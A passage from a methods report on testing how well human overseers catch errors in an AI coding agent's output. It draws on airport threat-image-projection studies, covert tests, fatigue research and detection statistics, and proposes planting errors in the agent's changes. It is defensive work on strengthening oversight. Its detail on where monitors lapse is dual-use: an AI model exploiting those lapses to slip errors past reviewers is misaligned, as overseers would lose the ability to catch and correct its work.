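The software draws on a library of X-ray images that show prohibited items without a bag around them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport with two such libraries, one for each type of X-ray machine. Each library held about 1,000 images of guns, knives, bombs and other items, and more than half showed bombs. Every item appeared in four images, taken from different angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the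 images each year.

As a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software may pick an image from the library and merge it into the X-ray at a random position. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags, and the airport in the study did it to 2.9%. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately sees a message. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes three messages. One confirms that the screener detected an inserted image, and another appears when the screener has not reported one within the time allowed. The third tells a screener who raised an alarm that the software had inserted nothing.

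If the message shows that the software inserted nothing, officers search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If the software inserted an image, the image disappears and the screener has to examine the X-ray again without it, because the bag belongs to a real passenger and might also contain a real weapon.

Airports often add up each screener's hits and misses every six months. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is below a minimum must retrain, and many airports require them to pass a test on interpreting X-rays before they return to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of CASRA, a Zurich research centre that supplies training and analysis software to airports, describes a program that puts the items a screener missed into that person's next training session. The program also checks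 the library of threat images against the EU's requirements, which include a maximum average hit rate so that airports can't fill the library with easy images.

Some systems show a complete, prepared X-ray of a bag with the item already inside. Airports use these mostly for checked luggage, where the screener doesn't have the passenger's bag at hand. Testers can inspect the prepared images beforehand and remove any that look odd. They can also insert prepared bags with nothing prohibited in them, which gives an accurate false alarm rate. Merged images can't provide one, because a passenger's bag that a screener rejects may really contain something prohibited, such as a large bottle of water. The same problem arises when a code reviewer queries one of the agent's ordinary changes, since the change might really be wrong. To get a dependable false alarm rate, testers should count only queries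 about changes they have already verified.

### How many test images a score needs

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 insertions shown to 728 screeners over four years to find out how reliable a screener's hit rate is. Reliability here means the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance, so a reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation is real. The researchers consider 0.7 enough to compare groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for an individual.

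About 100 test images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 during the first two and a half years, while the average hit rate was below 90%. As hit rates rose further, the same reliability required many more images per screener.

| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw fewer than the 324 images needed for a reliability of 0.8, and none saw as many as 728. If the airport had used that half-year's scores to decide who had to retrain, it would have had too little data on most of its screeners.

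Reliability fell even though the scores became more precise, because the differences between screeners shrank faster than the error in their scores. When nearly all screeners catch nearly every threat, their scores can't be used to tell who is better. For a screener who sees 100 images, the standard error is about four percentage points at a true hit rate of 80% and about two at 95%.

A company that wants to identify its weakest reviewers needs to show each reviewer enough planted errors, and they must be errors that some reviewers miss. If three in every 100 changes contained a planted error, the code reviewer would take about ten weeks to see 100 of them. But testers who want to estimate p(n) don't need to rank anyone, so they can use one result per person if they have enough people.

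The airport's hit rates may have risen because screeners improved through training and experience, or because they learned to recognise the test images. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. By a rough calculation, a screener who saw an average of 345 test images per half-year would have seen each image in the two libraries only once or twice in four years. But each item appears in four images, so the screener would have seen each item five or six times. Memory for particular images is therefore unlikely to explain much of the rise, although familiarity with the items might. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

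### Comparing the scores with covert tests

Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of covert tests at the same airport to find out whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. The airport recruited people to carry guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests.

Screeners with higher TIP hit rates also did better in the covert tests. In a statistical model that controlled for item type, checkpoint, machine type and test difficulty, the coefficient for TIP hit rate was 0.381. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher therefore had e^0.381, or 1.46, times the odds of finding the real item (95% confidence interval about 1.25 to 1.72). That corresponds to finding about 85% of items instead of 79%.

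The paper has some inconsistencies. Its text gives the odds ratio as 1.48, but the coefficient in its table corresponds to 1.46. It gives the number of covert tests as both 1,184 and 1,194, and the number of screeners as both 468 and 474. The counts for the four kinds of item add up to 1,483, which is more than either figure for the number of tests. The small discrepancies hardly affect the main result, but the item counts are a reason to be cautious about comparing, say, knives with bombs.

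The researchers averaged each screener's TIP results over the half-year before and the half-year after each covert test. They therefore showed that TIP and covert test results are correlated, but not that an airport could have used earlier TIP scores to predict later failures. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one dataset and none in another. The new analysis deserves more weight because it is much larger, but it covers only one airport.

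TIP hit rates were also higher than the covert-test hit rate. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who detects 90% of inserted images to detect 90% of real threats. A TIP score can therefore help an airport compare screeners or track them over time, but it doesn't measure how many weapons get through.

Covert tests don't give a single true detection rate either, because the result depends on how well the testers hide the item. In the model, the odds of detection in the most difficult tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. If screeners found 90% of items in the easiest tests, they would find about 52% in the most difficult ones. This estimate may exaggerate the effect of difficulty, because the airport's staff reassessed each test's difficulty after they knew the outcome and may have been more likely to rate a test as difficult if the screener had failed it.

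Rates from different programmes are even harder to compare. Common Dreams (2015) reported that US checkpoints found 5% of the fake weapons in covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security. The rate at the European airport was 79%. The US checkpoints may have been worse, the tests may have been harder, or both. The European figure also covers only items in bags at the X-ray machine, not items that testers carried on their bodies.

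The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, has acknowledged that the choice of test strongly affects the success rate. On a web page titled *Covert Testing*, archived in 2009, it said that it could return to its old test kits and report success rates in the high 90s, but would learn little from doing so. Its testers instead made the tests harder whenever officers began to detect them consistently. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the hit rate then can't show whether officers are getting better or worse unless the testers also keep some tests of fixed difficulty.

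Other governments and auditors have found problems. *Humans Are Still the Critical Factor in Aviation Security* (Krüger and Suchan, 2015) describes recent results of the German Federal Police's unannounced "reality tests" as alarming. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) observed 26 of the TSA's covert tests and recommended, among other things, that the agency improve the quality of the results it collects at airports.

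Covert tests are also too rare to assess individual screeners. The European screeners in the analysis averaged about 2.5 covert tests each over four years, compared with 345 inserted images every six months. In the United States, a TSA field official named Roering told Defense Daily that some officers might never face a covert test, and that this lack of realistic testing led to complacency. It is plausible that some officers are never tested, given thousands of officers and few testers, but Roering's claim about complacency is an opinion based on experience, not measurement.

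A company could combine the two methods in the same way. It could give reviewers errors from a library often enough to compare the reviewers' scores, and its security staff could occasionally slip a newly written error into one of the agent's changes. If reviewers who catch more library errors also catch more of the new ones, the library scores are evidence of how well reviewers catch errors from outside the library. Each reviewer would see very few new errors, so the company should pool those results across the whole group.

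### Unrealistic images and false reassurance

The hit rate on inserted images may be too high partly because some of them look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from one airport. They judged that 24% had visual flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to float at an angle in a neatly packed bag, or an item that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe. They rated 26% as showing an unrealistic situation, such as an item lying loose in a tray when a real attacker would have put it in a bag. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems.

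The researchers had asked the people who gave these ratings to look for flaws, and a busy screener might not notice them. Real weapons can look strange too. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that a screener may mistake a real machine gun for an artificial image because it looks too large for the bag.

Still, a modest number of unrealistic images could distort the score. If screeners caught all of the 34% of images that look unrealistic and 80% of the rest, their overall hit rate would be 87%, seven points above their hit rate on realistic images. Riz à Porta and colleagues also raise the security concern that screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of for weapons. The airport would then be training them in a skill that doesn't help against a real attacker.

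The forensic analysts in Houston recognised only 6% of their test cases as tests, but those were physical objects that staff had prepared individually. Software that merges an image at a random position cannot check whether the result makes sense. A program that alters code could leave similar traces, for example by deleting a permission check but leaving the comments that describe it. Testers should review each altered piece of code in context before using it.

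Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback can also mislead screeners who meet threats only through TIP. These screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no test image. Suppose a screener sees a suspicious shape, presses the button, and learns from the message that the software inserted nothing. Any threat in the bag must then be real, so the screener should be more concerned. But someone who has seen hundreds of test weapons and never a real one may be relieved instead. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to keep running covert tests, which remind screeners that a threat can be real.

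A reviewer could make the same mistake. If the company's software told reviewers after each query whether the change was a test, they might come to treat "not a test" as "not an error". It is safer to handle every query identically until someone has investigated the code. Testers should also copy the airports' second look by having a reviewer who catches a planted error check the whole change again when it comes back corrected, because the agent may have made its own mistake elsewhere in it.

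### Time on task, workload and breaks

EU rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray review, followed by at least ten minutes of other activity. In the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) says the limit probably comes from general research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening. Airports would like longer sessions, partly because many screeners now work in rooms away from the checkpoint and lose time whenever they change position. The thesis includes a laboratory study and a field study of whether longer sessions lead to more misses.

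In the laboratory study, 71 professional screeners did a simulated screening task for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without a break. Everyone took part twice, three to five weeks apart. An eighth of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and half did in the other. The researchers varied the order of the images so that the bags at the end were no harder than those at the beginning.

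The screeners' hit rate did not change significantly over the hour, with or without breaks. Their false alarm rate rose from the first 20 minutes to the second when half of the bags contained a prohibited item, and fell when only an eighth did. It then held steady in both conditions. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and didn't fall later.

The screeners had therefore shifted their criterion. The shift went one way in one session and the other way in the next, which tiredness can't easily explain. The screeners were more likely learning from experience how common the targets were, although the researchers had told them beforehand. Reviewers may also need to experience an error rate before they adjust to it, so testers should not assume that telling them "errors are very rare" has the same effect as weeks of correct output.

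#### Why the choice of sensitivity measure matters

The laboratory study also shows how d′ can mislead. By that measure, screeners were better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones when targets were rare, even though they spent less time on each bag. The researchers considered this implausible. d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much for harmless bags as for dangerous ones, and they concluded that this did not hold for the task. They estimated that suspicion varied only 0.65 times as much for harmless bags (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.89), so they used d_a, a related measure that allows for unequal variation.

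If the same were true of code, a reviewer who became less willing to flag changes could seem to have improved. The reviewer from the invented afternoon flags 85% of wrong changes and 10% of correct ones. Suppose the reviewer's judgement stays the same but the criterion rises until the reviewer flags only 1.1% of correct changes. With a ratio of 0.65, the hit rate falls to about 65%. The reviewer now misses more than twice as many wrong changes, yet d′ rises from 2.32 to 2.67.

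The researchers obtained the estimate of 0.65 by comparing the same people's hits and false alarms at the two target rates, assuming that the rate affects only the criterion. Their study therefore can't show whether rare targets also reduce sensitivity. Testers who accept the assumption can use the same method to estimate the ratio without asking reviewers to rate how sure they are.

#### Breaks and distress

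Breaks made no significant difference to hits, false alarms or sensitivity, but the group without breaks showed no decline that a break could have reversed. Mackworth's half-hour break did help people whose detections had already fallen.

The screeners without breaks did report more distress. CASRA, which described the study for airports, gives their average as 1.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 for the group with breaks. Both figures are low, and each person worked such an hour only twice. The researchers thought distress might affect performance if people had to do this several times a day for months.

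The study has other limits. The screeners knew it was a test, and a missed bomb had no consequences. Targets were far more common than at a real checkpoint, even in the session with fewer of them. The study was also too small to rule out a drop of two percentage points in the hit rate.

#### Longer sessions in real work

The field study addressed some of these limits. For four months, screeners at an international airport checked passengers' real bags from a separate room. The analysis covers 41 screeners, of whom 22 could work for up to an hour and 19 kept to the usual 20 minutes. The first group's sessions averaged 35 minutes. Their hit rate on TIP images was 85.5%, practically the same as the other group's 85.7%.

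Within the longer sessions, the change in hit rate over time depended on the workload, which the researchers measured in bags per minute. When the workload was one standard deviation above average, each additional standard deviation of time in the session reduced the odds of detecting a test image by about 19%. At an average workload, the estimated reduction was about 7%, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers classed the workload as high for only about 15% of the images.

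The results may look better than they would under a fixed schedule, because the screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. They ended at least 129 sessions early for reasons of their own, so the people still working after 50 minutes were probably those who felt most able to continue. Being free to stop might also explain why the group with longer sessions reported no significant increase in distress and felt more engaged than the other group.

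An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found a similar pattern at an Australian airport, using TIP data from sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell by about two percentage points, but only when screeners checked more than 5.4 bags a minute. In Buser's more detailed account, the hit rate under high workload fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the two-point figure may understate the loss at the end of the longest sessions.

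Neither field study could measure false alarms. In Buser's study, screeners sent a smaller share of all bags for a manual search as a session went on, and spent less time on each bag. This suggests that they became less ready to report something. But some of the bags they sent contained real prohibited items, such as bottles of water, and missing more of these would also have lowered the share.

A 2007 laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, in which screeners worked for four hours, provides better evidence of a criterion shift over long periods. Hits, false alarms and response times all fell after the first hour, while sensitivity did not change significantly. J. S. Rubinstein has proposed that people save effort by speeding up and reporting fewer targets when the work is long or heavy. That would explain why hits in the field fell mainly under high workload. It doesn't explain the laboratory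 sessions in which false alarms rose, so people probably adjust to both the effort involved and how often they find something.

These studies suggest that an hour of continuous checking matters more for the code reviewer when the queue is long. Testers who compare early and late failures should record how many changes each reviewer handles per hour, and avoid placing all the late failures on busy afternoons. They should also expect reviewers to differ widely. In the field study, differences between screeners accounted for about five times as much of the variation in hits as time, workload, date and time of day together. If the more careful reviewers happened to be in the early group, the late group would do worse even if six weeks of correct output had no effect.

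### What carries over to overseers of AI

Screeners never go through a long stretch without a test image. At an insertion rate of 2.9%, an average of about 33 bags separate one test image from the next, which is about six minutes at 5.4 bags a minute. TIP data therefore give some information about p(n) when n is around 33, but none about p(2,000). Scores would probably be lower with fewer insertions. In a simulation of camera surveillance by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, participants missed about 45% of threats when there were only two in two hours, and 25% when threats came more often.

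Screeners also have no single source to learn to trust. Each bag comes from a different passenger, so a screener learns little about the next bag from 1,000 harmless ones. The code reviewer, by contrast, sees 2,000 correct changes from the same agent and has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. The airport studies can therefore help predict the effects of long sessions and rare targets, but not the effect of learned trust.

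Screeners know broadly what to look for. New kinds of bomb appear, but guns, knives and explosives remain the main categories, and the TIP library contains examples of each. A reviewer of an AI model's work, however, may have to recognise a kind of error that nobody has listed. An inserted image also always adds something to the bag, so TIP results don't show how well reviewers would notice omissions.

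A screener has to clear or reject every bag, as a code reviewer has to approve or reject every change. Having to decide on every item may be part of the reason screeners' detection held up for an hour. The older vigilance experiments are probably a better guide for overseers who watch an agent's actions scroll past and intervene only when something looks wrong.

Screeners also get constant feedback, which most reviewers do not. Screeners learn within seconds whether they caught a test image, and the images they miss can be shown again in training. Most reviewers learn about a missed error only if it causes trouble later, and they may not find out even then.

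The airport found that its screeners detected a higher share of TIP images than of real items. A company should expect a similar gap. If its reviewers catch 90% of the errors in its library but only 79% of those its security staff slip in, it should plan for 21 missed errors in every 100 rather than 10. It should plan for more if the agent's own errors are harder to see than the ones its staff can think of.

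## Recording and calculating the loss of detection

Airport software automatically records every inserted image and the screener's response to it. A company that tests its code reviewers has to decide what to record. If it lists only the reviewers who flagged the planted error, it can calculate a hit rate, but it can't later determine whether the others had lost skill, started to require more evidence before flagging an error, or stopped opening files.

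### What to record for each output

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Whether the output was correct and, if not, the kind of error | Sorting decisions into hits, misses, false alarms and correct approvals |
| The overseer's judgement before seeing the model's answer, where possible | Measuring how far the answer changed that judgement |
| The final decision | Counting the errors that got through |
| Any flag or comment, with the reason | Finding out whether the overseer noticed the actual error |
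| Time from opening the output to deciding | Finding approvals that took only a few seconds |
| Checks run, such as files opened and tests repeated | Telling an error that nobody looked at from one that someone misjudged |
| Confidence in the decision | Finding out whether overseers know when they may be wrong |

Testers should record flags and final decisions separately, because people don't always act on what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessed teaching videos with the help of an AI judge whose ratings included planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings at similar rates after planted errors (21%) and correct ratings (17%). An expert who kept their own rating may have spotted the AI's error or ignored the AI, and the final rating doesn't show which. Similarly, a code reviewer might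 comment that a change with a missing permission check looks odd and approve it anyway, or reject it over a variable name without noticing the missing check.

A record of the checks can explain misses that would otherwise look like poor judgement. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught none of the wrong figures when it could not look up any lines in the company's accounts, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all with nine. In a related experiment, the model fixed the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. The model missed errors because it had not looked in the right place. Human reviewers can miss an error even when they do look in the right place, as some of Manzey and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

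Overseers' confidence is worth recording, but it can't replace a measure of detection. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports a correlation of 0.29 between students' confidence in their final decisions and their acceptance of incorrect AI advice, so the more confident students were somewhat more likely to have accepted bad advice. Testers should ask for confidence after the decision, since asking beforehand might prompt overseers to recheck the AI's output.

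### Why testers need unaided judgements of the same cases

A low score on the cases where the model was wrong doesn't show how much harm the model did, because people might have found those cases hard anyway. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper (2025) had 223 dermatologists judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. They judged each image without help, then saw an AI system's rating and could change their answer. They knew that the system was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its 24 ratings were wrong. The wrong ratings came in random order, so there was no reliable stretch.

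| | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,115 judgements with wrong advice | 569 (51%) | 490 (44%) |
| 4,237 judgements with correct advice | 2,853 (67%) | 2,986 (70%) |

After seeing the AI's advice, the dermatologists were 26.5 percentage points less accurate on the five cases where the AI was wrong than on the cases where it was right. They were already 16.3 points less accurate on those five cases before seeing any advice, because the cases happened to be harder. The advice added the other 10.2 points: wrong advice lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and correct advice raised it by 3.1. Without the unaided judgements, a tester might have attributed the whole gap to the advice.

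Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, makes this comparison part of a framework called the Resilience Stress Test. For the cases where the advice is wrong, it defines three quantities:

B⁻ = share of judgements that are correct before the advice

CP⁻ = share that are correct after the advice

Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻

For the dermatologists, B⁻ is 0.510, CP⁻ is 0.439 and Δ⁻ is −0.071 (95% confidence interval −0.090 to −0.053). Liu also applied the definitions to an earlier study in which 258 people planned trips with AI advice. CP⁻ ranged from 0.209 to 0.721 across six versions of the task, but most of this variation was already present in B⁻. Complexity seemed to make people more vulnerable to wrong advice, but its effect was no longer significant after adjustment for B⁻. On average, wrong advice lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

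In code review, the agent's answer is the code itself, so reviewers can't make a judgement before seeing it. Testers can still hide the agent's summary and test results until the reviewer has judged the code. But asking for a judgement first may change how people treat the advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that people who had already formed a view were very sceptical of AI advice that contradicted it. A reviewer who had to judge every change first might therefore stay more alert than usual for the whole six weeks.

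*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) avoided this by having people classify the same images alone in one session and with AI advice in another, with the sessions at least a day apart in the laboratory version. That works for images, but a reviewer who had already seen the deleted permission check would probably remember it. It is safer to compare the main group with randomly chosen reviewers who see the change without the summary, although comparing different people makes the estimate less precise.

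### Whether fewer hits mean lower sensitivity

Suppose that reviewers who encounter the failure early flag 80% of wrong changes and 10% of correct ones, while those who encounter it late flag 65% and 4%. The late group misses 35% of wrong changes, compared with 20% for the early group. Yet d′ is practically the same, at 2.12 early and 2.14 late, while the criterion, c, rises from 0.22 to 0.68.

But d′ assumes equal variation in suspicion, which did not seem to hold for the baggage screeners. The formula for d_a, the measure their researchers used instead, is:

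d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the standard deviation of suspicion for correct outputs divided by that for wrong outputs. The term in square brackets is the distance between the two average levels of suspicion, in standard deviations of the wrong outputs. The square root converts that distance into units of a typical standard deviation across both kinds of output. When s is 1, the square root is 1 and d_a equals d′.

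With s at 0.65, the value Buser estimated for baggage X-rays, the early group's d_a is

1.186 × [0.842 + 0.65 × 1.282] = 1.99

and the late group's is

1.186 × [0.385 + 0.65 × 1.751] = 1.81

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.14 |
| d_a with s = 0.65 | 1.99 | 1.81 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.68 |

Sensitivity has therefore held steady or fallen, depending on an assumption about s. At the low end of the confidence interval for Buser's estimate (0.41), d_a falls by 0.35 between the early and late groups, and at the high end (0.89) by only 0.04. The change disappears when s is about 0.97. Earlier X-ray studies also put s at around 0.6, but the ratio for code could be quite different. Unless testers have estimated s for their own task, they should report the result for several values. The rise in the criterion is more secure.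 A version of c that allows for unequal variation,

c_a = −√2 × s × [z(H) + z(F)] / [√(1 + s²) × (1 + s)],

goes from 0.21 to 0.64 when s is 0.65.

Even if s were known exactly, a fall of 0.18 could easily be due to chance. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives an example in which an estimate of d′ from 100 wrong and 100 correct cases has a standard error of about 0.25. The difference between two such estimates would have a standard error of about 0.35, or twice the fall.

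#### Rates of zero and pooled results

If reviewers raise no false alarms, F is zero and z(F) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. A reviewer who queries none of 50 correct changes then gets an F of 0.5/51, or 0.0098, and one who queries none of 335 gets 0.5/336, or 0.0015. If both have a hit rate of 50%, d′ is 2.33 for the first and 2.97 for the second, although neither raised a false alarm. Testers should therefore calculate F from the same number of correct changes in the early and late groups.

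Researchers can also make false alarms more informative by including some correct changes that look wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. For code, such a change might move a permission check to another file, where it still works.

Each overseer provides only one result for the first failure, so testers have to calculate one d′ for the whole group. This pooled d′ can be lower than the individual values if reviewers use different criteria. Suppose every reviewer has a d′ of 2, but half have a c of −0.5 and the other half a c of 0.5. Their combined hit rate is 81% and their combined false alarm rate is 19%, which give a d′ of only 1.77. If reviewers start with similar criteria and drift apart over six weeks, the group's d′ will fall even if nobody has become worse at judging code. Testers can check for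 this drift by comparing how much individual false alarm rates vary at the start and end of the stretch.

### How long a lasting failure goes unnoticed

When the model keeps failing after the onset, testers can also measure how long overseers take to notice. They can measure this delay in hours, which matter most for the damage done, or in the number of wrong outputs an overseer opens before noticing. The number of outputs is a fairer measure of attention, because an overseer can't notice an error in an output they haven't opened.

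Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses it to study how long AI agents work before they fail at a task. In a test of oversight, the event is the overseer's first flag, and the survival curve S(t) is the share of overseers who haven't flagged anything by the t-th wrong output. The hazard is the chance that an overseer who hasn't flagged anything yet will flag the next wrong output.

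As an invented example, 20 reviewers receive one wrong change a day for ten days. Two of them go on leave after the second.

| Wrong change | Reviewers yet to notice | Number who flag it | Hazard | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 45% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 39% |
| 5 to 10 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 39% |

Each value of S(t) is the previous value multiplied by the share of remaining reviewers who did not flag the change. After the second change, for example, S(t) is 0.60 × 9/12 = 0.45. The two reviewers who went on leave are counted until they left and then drop out of the calculation. Their results are called censored, and this way of including them is called the Kaplan–Meier method. The method is valid only if the reviewers' absence is unrelated to how attentive they are.

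Testers should also account for the six reviewers who hadn't noticed by the end. Without them, the average is 1.5 wrong changes before noticing, which is true only of the 12 who noticed. If everyone in a second team noticed, on average at the third wrong change, that team would look slower by this measure. But it would protect customers better, because its reviewers would approve an average of two wrong changes each before the first flag, compared with 4.2 for the first team. The first team's figure is the sum of S(t) over the ten changes. Testers should report this sum along with the share of reviewers who hadn't noticed by the end. They can also report the median, which is two wrong changes for the first team, but a team has no median if more than half of its reviewers never notice.

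If the hazard stayed at 40%, fewer than 1% of reviewers would still be unaware after ten wrong changes. In the example the hazard falls instead, which could happen because reviewers become less attentive, but also if their attention stays the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that when a group of AI agents contains members with different constant hazards, those with high hazards drop out sooner, so the hazard of the remaining group falls. The same can happen with reviewers. Suppose half of them have a 70% chance of noticing each wrong change and the other half have a 10% chance. The group's hazard is then 40% at the first change, 25% at the second and 16% at the third, although no reviewer's chance has changed.

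Testers should record that a reviewer "had not noticed after ten errors", not that the reviewer would never notice. A reviewer with a 10% chance of noticing each error has about a 35% chance of missing all ten, and may notice the eleventh. If the share of reviewers who have not noticed is still falling when the test ends, more would notice in a longer test. A long flat stretch in that curve is better evidence that some reviewers are not reading the changes at all, and the record of which files they opened can confirm it.

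False alarms can make detection look faster than it is. A reviewer who queries 10% of changes at random has a 65% chance of querying at least one of ten wrong changes, without having noticed anything. Testers should therefore count a detection only if the reviewer's reason matches the error. They should also draw the same curve for the comparison group whose agent never starts to fail.

Incident records can't replace such a test. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collected 36 public incidents involving AI systems and found a median time to detection of 72 hours. The median was two hours for infrastructure failures, which tend to set off automatic alerts, and 720 hours for failures in the evaluation of the systems themselves. These times describe whole organisations, and they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a case study of silent failures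 in one system of AI agents, acknowledges that its records also contain only failures that were eventually discovered. Testers who cause a failure know when it began and can count everyone who missed it.

### The chess experiment

An experiment with chess puzzles shows what a detailed record makes possible. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022), Chong, Zhang and colleagues studied 100 people who knew the rules of chess. They later published the procedure and records in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023). After three practice puzzles, each person solved 30 more of similar difficulty. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw an AI assistant's suggestion and made a final move, which could differ from the first. They then learned whether the final move was good or bad and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. A good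 move earned five points, a bad one lost five, and a total above 40 earned a bonus.

The researchers controlled the suggestions with a chess program that ranked the possible moves. A good suggestion was the best move available, and a bad one was the seventh best, which they made sure always put the player at a disadvantage. For half of the participants, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. For the other half, the rates were reversed.

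Liu reanalysed the records with a form of the Resilience Stress Test designed for lasting failures. In the group whose advice got worse, 69.6% of final moves were good in puzzles 11 to 20. The rate fell to 20.8% in the next five puzzles and rose to 32.8% in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable change, so neither tiredness nor harder puzzles can easily explain the drop.

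Someone who copied every suggestion would have gone from about 80% good moves to about 20%, which is close to what happened at first. This doesn't prove that the participants copied everything, because a person who rejects a bad suggestion can still choose another bad move. The later recovery suggests that some of them began to rely less on the AI.

#### Calculating retained function

To summarise the loss, Liu divides performance in each period, q(t), by performance before the change, q₀:

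p(t) = q(t) / q₀

The deepest loss, D, is 1 minus the lowest value of p. The average loss, L, is the mean of 1 − p over the periods after the change, where any period better than the baseline counts as no loss. The retained-function score, FR, is 1 − L. For the chess players:

p for puzzles 21 to 25 = 0.208 / 0.696 = 0.299, a loss of 0.701

p for puzzles 26 to 30 = 0.328 / 0.696 = 0.471, a loss of 0.529

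L = (0.701 + 0.529) / 2 = 0.615

FR = 1 − 0.615 = 0.385

The players therefore kept about 39% of their earlier performance (95% confidence interval 32% to 46%), and D is 0.701. Liu also checked recovery in the 48 players who had made good moves at least 30% of the time before the change. Only four of them (8.3%) got back to 90% of their own baseline in the last five puzzles.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. When Liu used all of the first 20 puzzles as the baseline, FR rose to 0.443. That implies a baseline rate of about 60.5% and a rate of only about 51% in the first ten puzzles, so the players were still improving or learning to use the advice. Either baseline is defensible, but testers should choose one before they see the results.

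FR also mixes the harm from following bad advice with the loss of good advice. Suppose someone finds good moves 30% of the time alone and 70% of the time with good advice. If this person recognises bad advice and ignores all of it, performance drops to 30% and FR is 0.43, although the bad advice did no harm. Δ⁻ would show this because it compares final moves with unaided moves on the same puzzles.

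Chance lowers the score for individuals too, because bad periods count as losses and good ones don't offset them. A player whose true rate stays at 70% would have an average FR of about 0.88 if testers measured that rate in blocks of five puzzles. An FR below 1 is therefore not evidence of harm without a comparison group whose advice never changed.

A company should also measure q as the hit rate, the share of errors a reviewer catches, rather than as the share of correct decisions. A reviewer who approves everything unread would be right 100% of the time during the reliable stretch. If one change in five then became wrong, the reviewer would still be right 80% of the time and have an FR of 0.80 without catching a single error. The baseline hit rate should come from the group that meets the failure early, because the late group has no errors to catch before the failure starts. With hit rates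 of 85% in the early group and 50% in the late group, FR is 0.59.

The chess players are a poor guide to p(n) for a long stretch, because they saw about four bad suggestions in the first 20 puzzles and learned the result of every move. But their results do show the need to record behaviour as well as ratings. In the original analysis, Chong and colleagues found that people's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. Many blamed themselves for bad results and kept relying on a poor assistant, which a tester who tracked only confidence in the AI would have missed.

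### What it costs to resist bad advice

People who resist a model's advice may also reject it when it is right, so testers have to measure how people respond to good advice as well as bad. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initially wrong judgements that people correct after good advice. The counterpart for bad advice is relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of initially correct judgements that people keep despite that advice.

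Liu calculated both values for the dermatologists and for an earlier study by Küper and Krämer, in which 244 people assigned artworks to periods. That study also had 24 cases, five of them with wrong advice, but the participants were not experts.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before wrong advice (B⁻) | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after wrong advice (CP⁻) | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change (Δ⁻) | −17.2 points | −7.1 points |
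| Kept a correct judgement despite bad advice (RSR) | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Corrected a wrong judgement after good advice (RAIR) | 30.6% | 10.0% |

The dermatologists lost less from bad advice but also made much less use of good advice. Their experience may explain this, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

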